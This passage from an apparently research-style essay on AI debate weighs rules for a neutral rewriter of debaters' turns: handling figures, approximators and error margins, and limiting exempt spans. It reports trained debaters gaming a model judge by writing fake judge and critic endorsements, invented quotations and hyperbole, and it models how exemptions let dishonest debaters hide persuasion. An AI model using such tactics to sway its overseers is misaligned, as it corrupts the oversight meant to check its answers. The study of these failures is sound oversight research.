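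Prompting the models to check statistics didn't solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley scored reliance on the source from 0 (following the others) to 1 (following the source). A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 distinguished the two cases better, with reductions of 0.22 and 0.04, while two open models relied on the impossible statistics more than before.

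Nobody seems to have tested how model judges respond to relative and absolute versions of the same effect in a debate. The medical results are therefore the main evidence on the choice between the two versions, and they apply to models only by analogy.

### Four rules, from safest to riskiest

The web service debater wrote that mean response time "rose a staggering 2.5%, from 40.0 to 41.0 ms". If the service handles ten million requests a day, the same debater could have written that the update makes users wait an extra 42 days every year. The opponent could have called the rise one thousandth of a second. The rewriter could apply any of four rules to such figures:

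| Rule | Result for the debater's sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the figure and delete the adjective | "rose 2.5%, from 40.0 to 41.0 ms" |
| Convert units by program | Unchanged, because both times are already in milliseconds |
| Round to the precision the data support | Unchanged, although "2.500%" would become "2.5%" |
| Add the missing baseline or absolute value | "rose 2.5% (1.0 ms), from 40.0 to 41.0 ms" |

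**Deleting the adjective** can't damage the figure. The rule should also cover phrases such as "a mere" and "a whopping". Words of comparison need more care, because *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that their framing can push models towards particular errors even when the question is unambiguous. The house style could put every comparison in the form "from 40.0 to 41.0 ms", instead of letting one debater write "more" and the other "less". The rule fails when the adjective is part of the claim. In "a statistically significant 2.5%", the adjective refers to the result of a statistical test, so a rewriter that deletes "significant" as praise removes evidence. The rule also doesn't remove any of the slants in the drug example.

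Converting units stops a debater from making a delay sound long by giving it in microseconds, or short by giving it in seconds. A program should do the conversion, since a model can miscopy digits. But even a correct conversion can break a calculation. For example, an opponent might multiply 200 requests per second by 0.0410 seconds to get an average of 8.2 requests in the system. If the program converts only the time to milliseconds, the judge reads "200 × 41.0 = 8.2", which looks like the opponent's mistake.

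A rewriter can also change a figure's meaning by shortening "percentage points" to "%". An error rate that goes from 2.0% to 2.5% has risen by 0.5 percentage points, or by 25%. A literal reader who sees "rose by 0.5%" will think the rise was one-fiftieth of its true size.

Converting fractions to a common denominator would prevent the error in the treatment study, because 5 of 100 and 80 of 800 would become 5% and 10%. However, the percentages omit the number of patients, which affects how far the judge should trust them. The program should print both the percentage and the counts, as in "5% (5 of 100)" and "10% (80 of 800)".

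**Rounding** removes digits that the evidence can't support. In the example, the two times are correct to the nearest 0.1 ms, so the true rise is at least (40.95 − 40.05) / 40.05, or 2.2%, and at most (41.05 − 39.95) / 39.95, or 2.8%. "2.5%" is a fair summary, but "2.500%" is too precise. Rounding may also help human judges. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that people who read round numbers in news stories later estimated the precise values better than people who had read the precise values.

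Rounding too far can decide the argument. A program that rounds 2.5% to a whole number must give 2% or 3%, and either result helps one debater. If the team has promised its customers a mean of at most 41 ms, rounding 41.4 ms to 41 ms hides that the mean is over the limit.

Rounding can also make a true claim less convincing to a model. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) asked models to check claims against evidence, then rounded the claims' figures and added "about", so that $1,025 became "about 1000 dollars". The share of true claims that GPT-4o accepted fell from 80% to 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 83% to 61%. GPT-5's share hardly changed. Some of the difference may come from the choice of claims, because only 170 of the 260 true ones were suitable for rounding. Replacing the figures with ranges reduced acceptance by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash even more.

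Imprecise claims are also harder to refute. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a method that restates each claim as precisely as its evidence allows, and warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system seem trustworthy. A rewriter that rounded freely would give weak debaters this advantage. It rarely has information about how accurate a measurement was, so it should round only when the debater's own figures show that the extra digits are unsupported, as with "2.500%".

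**Adding a baseline or absolute value** is the best remedy for the slants in the drug example, but also the riskiest. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving relative and absolute measures together. Cochrane argues against reporting relative values alone because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, people perceive a smaller risk when they see the baseline before the increase.

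The danger is that a rewriter that adds figures becomes a source of evidence. How serious this is depends on where the figure comes from:

| Origin of the added figure | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic on the debater's own figures | 41.0 − 40.0 = 1.0 ms | The program adds it automatically. |
| The source the debater cites | The debater wrote only "rose 2.5%", and the cited test report gives 40.0 and 41.0 ms. | The program prints the figures with a label naming the report. |
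| Anywhere else | Competing services average 60 ms. | Leave it to the debaters. |

The first kind is fairly safe, because the judge could have worked it out from the turn. It isn't perfectly neutral, since "1.0 ms" may weaken the impression that "2.5%" makes, but both debaters face the same rule. The same applies to the missing half of a probability, so "a 40% chance of failure" is followed by "and a 60% chance of success". The program should add these figures, because the pass-through procedure treats any figure the rewriter adds as an error.

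The second kind requires the program to find the right numbers, and a report may contain several baselines, such as the response time last week, last month and a year ago, which may differ. If the program can't identify the baseline behind the 2.5%, it should ask the debater to supply it. If the debater refuses, the program should add a short notice beside the figure, such as "baseline not given".

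A comparison can mislead even when its baseline is complete. The debater may have picked the busiest week since the update, and both averages could still be correct for the dates given. It is the opponent's job to object, which requires knowing the figures for the other weeks.

### Figures in calculations and figures for effect

The rewriter's freedom to change a figure should depend on how the argument uses it. In the web service debate, 40.0 and 41.0 are used to calculate the 2.5% and, through Little's law, to derive the claim about the backlog. If the rewriter changes any of these figures, the judge may no longer be able to reproduce the results. No later step depends on the "42 days" of waiting, which is there to impress.

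A program can find many of these links by trying simple operations on the figures in the debate and recording matches, such as 41.0 / 40.0 − 1 = 0.025. It should search both debaters' turns, because one debater may calculate with a figure that the other used only for effect. With many figures, some matches will be coincidences, but a false match only makes the program leave unchanged a figure it could have converted.

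The program should copy figures in a calculation exactly. If the house style requires another unit, the program can convert the whole calculation or print a converted copy beside the original, but it should never change one input alone. When a figure is used for effect, the program can convert it to the house unit and drop unsupported digits. A missing baseline matters most for these figures. For "42 days", the program could prompt for the number of requests, and the judge would then see that the figure means one millisecond on each of 3.65 billion requests a year.

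A calculation can also be there for effect, but it has steps that the judge or the opponent can check, unlike an isolated total such as "42 days".

### Approximators and error margins

Words such as "about", "at least" and "up to" are part of the figure, because they determine which values would make the claim true. The protected span should include them, as in the earlier remedy for a dropped "about". A rewriter that treats them as padding, or as interchangeable, changes the claim:

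| Original | What it allows | Tempting rewording | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "about 41.0 ms" | Values near 41.0 | "41.0 ms" | An estimate becomes a measurement. |
| "at least 41.0 ms" | 41.0 or more | "about 41.0 ms" | The true value may now be lower. |
| "up to 41.0 ms" | 41.0 or less | "41.0 ms" | A maximum looks like a typical value. |

"Up to" is especially useful to a dishonest debater. If response times are "up to 900 ms", only one request in a million may have taken that long. The rewriter has to keep the phrase, and the opponent can reply with the mean response time.

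Readers often take round numbers as approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that speakers can acceptably call 52 "50", but calling 50 "52" seems misleading. Converting a round number can therefore add precision that nobody claimed, as when a program turns "60 miles" into "96.56 km". The program should round the result to a similar precision, "about 100 km", and keep the original beside it. If the debater wrote "exactly 60 miles", the word "exactly" belongs in the protected span too, because it rules out the approximate reading.

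Debaters can also exploit this looseness. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* gives the example of a university that calls itself "top ten" because "top six" would reveal that it came sixth. The rewriter can't correct this without outside information, but the opponent can give the exact rank.

An error margin can decide a debate by itself. Suppose the two mean response times were 40.0 ± 0.8 and 41.0 ± 0.8 ms. If the errors are independent, the margin of the difference is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 ms. The rise is then 1.0 ± 1.1 ms, so there may have been no rise. A rewriter that dropped the margins to make the sentence plainer would make a doubtful rise look definite. A rewriter that converts the units must also convert the margin, or 41.0 ± 0.8 ms could become 0.0410 ± 0.8 s.

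Margins can also persuade. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) report 12 studies with 17,615 participants in total. In all but one, people were more likely to follow numerical advice if it came with a confidence interval, a range that expresses its uncertainty, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. A debater thus has a reason to invent a margin, and Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that a model judge may not notice.

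A program can catch the crudest inventions. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion and n is the sample size. In one of Pradhan and Goley's examples, p was 75% and n was 2,400, which gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points. The source had reported 0.03. A program that finds such a gap shouldn't correct the margin, because the debater would then appear to have made a different claim. It should print the debater's figure unchanged, with a note that a simple sample of 2,400 would give about ±1.7 points. For averages such as response times, the program also needs to know how much individual requests varied, so the house style should require debaters to state the spread and the sample size with every margin.

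## What debaters do with an exemption, and rules that limit it

Debaters can use every kind of protected span to persuade somewhat, and these spans matter more once a rewriter makes the surrounding prose neutral. In the web service debate, the rewriter removes "plainly broke the service", but the judge may still see the early tester's word "catastrophe" and the function name `bulletproof_flush`. If turns that use protected spans this way win more often, training makes them more common, even if the debater never reasons about the rewriter.

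### When the shift pays

A small model shows when this happens. Suppose each word of prose adds an amount c to a turn's persuasiveness through its content and a further amount d through its delivery. The rewriter removes d and keeps c. A word that the debater puts in a protected span for effect adds e, which the rewriter has to leave alone. If the limit is W words per turn and s of them are in such spans, the persuasion that reaches the judge is

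P = c(W − s) + es = cW + (e − c)s

A debater gains by moving words into spans if e > c. Without a rewriter, the debater would gain only if e > c + d, because prose would keep its delivery. The rewriter therefore creates a new incentive to move words when e is between c and c + d.

The incentive is stronger for the debater with the wrong answer, whose content is usually weaker. In an invented example, c is 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, d and e are 2 for both, and W is 150. The judge picks the wrong answer with a probability equal to that side's share of the total persuasion.

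| Arrangement | Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriter | 750 | 450 | 38% |
| Rewriter, nothing exempt | 450 | 150 | 25% |
| Rewriter, spans exempt without limit | 450 | 300 | 40% |
| Rewriter, at most 30 exempt words | 450 | 180 | 29% |

In this model, an unlimited exemption cancels all of the rewriter's benefit. The honest debater doesn't use it, because plain prose about a good case (3 per word) is worth more than a decorated span (2). The dishonest debater fills its turn with exempt spans. The second row looks best only because the model leaves out the damage that rewording does to evidence. The model also assumes that the hundredth boast works as well as the first, which is surely false, so real debaters would probably move only some of their text into exempt spans.

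The word limit restrains debaters only if exempted words count towards it. If they don't, a debater can add a decorated span without giving up any prose, and gains by doing so whenever e is above zero. The limit should therefore count every exempted word that the debater chose, but not the context that the program adds.

### What debaters learned in training

The best evidence that debaters would find and exploit an exemption is the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. It can only show how readily debaters learn through training to use whatever sways a judge, because it did not test a rewriter or any exemption.

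The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. In the debate condition, the model wrote a solution, then critiqued it in a separate role. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. A third condition rewarded correct answers directly, without the judge, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

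Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with direct rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct rewards. The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its highest level with the critic but fell in the baseline, even as the baseline solver's rewards kept rising.

The baseline solver had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of a critic who wasn't there. About 90% of its outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. One solution to a counting puzzle from late in training gives the wrong answer, 128, followed by a remark that the critic "can't find flaws" and several that the judge finds the logic clean. The judge accepted it, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language. The judge's written evaluations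 also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

A rewriter would probably delete a remark like "the judge has confirmed this line" from prose. If code were fully exempt from rewriting, a debater could put the remark in a code comment and the rewriter would leave it intact.

With a critic in the game, the solver didn't develop these habits, but the critic developed others. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It made some good critiques, such as pointing out a skipped step, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problem. It also learned to use the bold type, capitals and invented quotations mentioned earlier. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe the critic demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

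When the critic could write at any length, the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty each time the critic exceeded them, prevented this, and all three gave similar peak accuracy. The researchers still think the limits have a drawback, because a critic with so few words can't explain a subtle error clearly, and the judge may then miss it. This drawback may not show up in competition mathematics, where one wrong step often invalidates a solution and the critic can point it out briefly.

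Another of their results suggests that a trick in a protected span would spread quickly. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A boastful comment that sways the judge in one debate about code will probably sway it in most of them.

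Research outside debate gives more direct evidence that blocking one way for a model to score well can push it toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, a program that scores answers, and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but on open-ended factual questions they also became more confident and less accurate. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. A neutral rewriter blocks several ways of influencing the judge at once, and protected spans are an obvious alternative for debaters to use.

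How quickly debaters exploit an exemption may depend on how hard the exempt span is to write. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once a model began to exploit a judge's bias, its use of the shortcut usually surged over the next 100 training steps. The exception was a bias towards a rigid format, which the researchers think was hard for their small model to produce. Code comments and loaded quotations are easy to produce, so debaters would probably exploit them early.

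### Four rules compared

In the model, a rule can limit the exemption by lowering e, the persuasion in each exempted word, or s, the number of exempted words. The table compares full exemption with three ways of limiting it.

| Rule | Damage to content | Persuasion left in | Cost to an honest debater | Ease of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exemption | None, if software copies the spans | All of it | None | Very easy: compare characters |
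| Canonical forms | Small: a helpful name or comment may suffer | Mainly loaded quotations and slanted figures | Small | Easy for code and simple algebra, impossible for some formulas |
| Separate fields | None to the spans, but their link to the claim may weaken | Most of it, though out of the prose | Moderate: the format takes effort | Easy for format, harder for whether an item belongs |
| Caps | None to what remains, but some evidence may be missing | A limited amount, probably the most potent | High if the case needs a long proof or many quotations | Very easy: count |

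Full exemption is hard to improve on when nobody trains or selects debaters against the judge. An off-the-shelf model that argues one case has little chance to discover what sways the judge in a code comment. Once training rewards the model for winning, the exemption becomes the weak point, because the model can learn to persuade the judge through text the rewriter leaves alone.

Canonical forms lower e by removing loaded comments, names and decoration. They don't affect quotations, so a debater trained under this rule would probably quote more often and choose more dramatic passages. The rules for figures have a similar gap, because the debater still chooses what to compare.

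Separate fields make the debater sort its material. For the web service turn, the form might look like this:

| Field | What it accepts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Prose, which the rewriter restyles | The update slows the service, so the team should not keep it. |
| Evidence | Checked quotations, source identifiers, measured figures | Mean response time: 40.0 ms before, 41.0 ms after |
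| Calculation | Formulas and code in canonical form | 41.0 / 40.0 − 1 = 2.5% |

If debaters must link their support to a claim, a quotation that supports no claim stands out, and the opponent can ask what it is for. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* used prompts that required debaters to state distinct claims, label the support for each as evidence or principle, and explain the logical link between claim and support. These prompts can be copied, but the study didn't compare the format with free prose, so it provides no evidence that the format helps.

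The nearest evidence comes from a side experiment without a critic, in which Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps, each with a character limit, to make the judge's work easier. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics. Having software sort the turn instead of the model could avoid most of this problem, since the software already has the type and position of every span. It would need to keep each claim linked to its evidence, or the judge would have to guess which figure supports which sentence.

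A cap on exempted text lowers s, and the closest precedent is the word limits in Kenton and colleagues' debates. Like the limits on quotations discussed earlier, the cap should be generous, and it should apply to the total per turn, not to each span. Word counts are a poor measure of code and formulas, so the program could count characters there. It would convert the span to canonical form first, so that only what the judge sees counts toward the cap. If an argument depends on 200 lines of code, the debater can show the ten that matter and store the rest where the opponent can find it. Less exempted text also leaves models less room to send each other hidden signals.

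A cap's weakness is that it raises e while lowering s. A debater with 30 exempt words will choose the 30 that work best, and a dishonest one may choose the tester's "catastrophe". An honest debater will use them for its best evidence, but may need more than 30.

Canonical forms and a cap work well together, because the cap limits the quotations that canonical forms can't handle. I would add fields only if software did the sorting.

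### Leaving the slant to the opponent

One could object that debate doesn't need a rewriter because the opponent can already counter slant. Without a rewriter, there is no trusted model to miscopy a figure or attribute to a debater a claim it didn't make, and there is no exemption to exploit. Arnesen and colleagues improved judges' accuracy by training debaters to win, without restyling their arguments. Kenton and colleagues go further and argue that how the critic argues hardly matters, because they discard the critique after training and keep only the solver. Even a critic that lies has served its purpose if the solver ends up correct.

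Several experiments support relying on an opponent. When Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges, a lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy. Debate was more robust, especially for the weaker judge, but a lone adviser arguing for the right answer helped more than debate did. In a 2026 study of debate, the research group Arcadia Alignment selected the solutions that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, heavier selection made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the decline.

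But an opponent doesn't always help. In three of the five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked answers much less often once they had a critique to read, and a judge that accepts critiques without checking them will also accept a slanted quotation.

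The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is only weak evidence that opponents fail to neutralise rhetoric, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to answer the slant. The 88 participants (30%) who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. An opponent who pointed out the slant might therefore help. However, this is only a correlation, and people who noticed the slant may have been more careful readers in general.

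An opponent who points out the other side's tone also uses up words that could have refuted its argument, while a rewriter removes the tone without using either debater's words. The strongest result for relying on a critic depended on a word limit, without which the critic itself ruined the training. For these reasons I doubt that an opponent is enough when the judge is weak, but no experiment has compared an opponent with a rewriter.

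### An experiment that would decide

The comparison needs questions with known answers, where the arguments depend on protected spans. Code would come from programming problems, formulas from mathematics problems, quotations from stories, and numbers and citations from claims about published data sets. Two debaters would argue for assigned answers under five arrangements, one with no rewriting and one for each of the four rules.

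Before any training, researchers would generate one set of debates and pass the same transcripts through every arrangement, so that only the rule differs. Each debater should write its turns without seeing the opponent's rewritten text, because that text would vary by arrangement and could change the replies. They would then train a separate copy of the debaters under each arrangement, with the judge reading the processed text, and repeat the measurements on new questions.

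They would record three things at both stages:

- Judge accuracy, with "undecided" as a permitted verdict. If the judge had to choose, the wrong answer's win rate would just be 100% minus accuracy. With the extra option, a rule that strips out evidence should produce more undecided verdicts, and one that lets persuasion through should produce more wrong ones.
- Span survival, meaning the share of spans, and of whole debates, in which the evidence passes its check. Spans that a cap leaves out need a separate count.
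- The win rate of wrong answers, w. The figure that matters most is the change under each rule, w(after training) − w(before training).

The second stage is essential because someone has to look at what a model writes after optimising against the fix. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of texts can't show whether a fix removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or did harm, even if the scorer knows the truth about every text. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show success. They also recommend tracking other features, such as length and expressed confidence. For exemptions, these features should include the number of exempted words per turn and how emotional the quotations are.

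To find where debaters trained under full exemption put their persuasion, researchers could convert the exempt spans in their debates to canonical form and show the debates to the judge again. If wrong answers then win much less often, the debaters had been hiding persuasion in comments, names and decoration. If wrong answers win about as often as before, the persuasion is in the quotations, the choice of figures or the argument itself.

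One judge wouldn't be enough, because debate may affect judges differently. When Carro and colleagues let model judges rely on their own knowledge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The experiment should include a second model judge that played no part in training, and people should judge at least some of the debates. Detecting a rise in wrong verdicts from 20% to 25% with 80% probability would take about 1,100 independent debates per arrangement. Each arrangement would also need several training runs, because runs differ by chance.

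All this is expensive, but Arcadia Alignment's method offers a cheaper trial. Instead of training a debater, they sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then worked out which ones a debater would pick if it chose the most persuasive of several for the judge. The debater's side cost about $500 per question. Leaving out the rebuttals would reduce the number of samples from more than 50,000 to about 2,550, though the rewriter would have to process each one. This method can find only tricks that the model already uses occasionally, and it can't show a trick spreading from one question to the next. Rules that fail the trial can be dropped, but the rest still need the full test.

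The results after training would point to different choices:

| Result | Choice it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answers win no more often without a rewriter than under the best rule | No rewriting |
| Wrong answers gain under full exemption but not under canonical forms | Canonical forms |
| Wrong answers still gain under canonical forms, mostly through quotations | Canonical forms with a cap on quoted text |
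| Caps or fields lead to many more undecided verdicts and few fewer wrong ones | A higher cap, or no fields |
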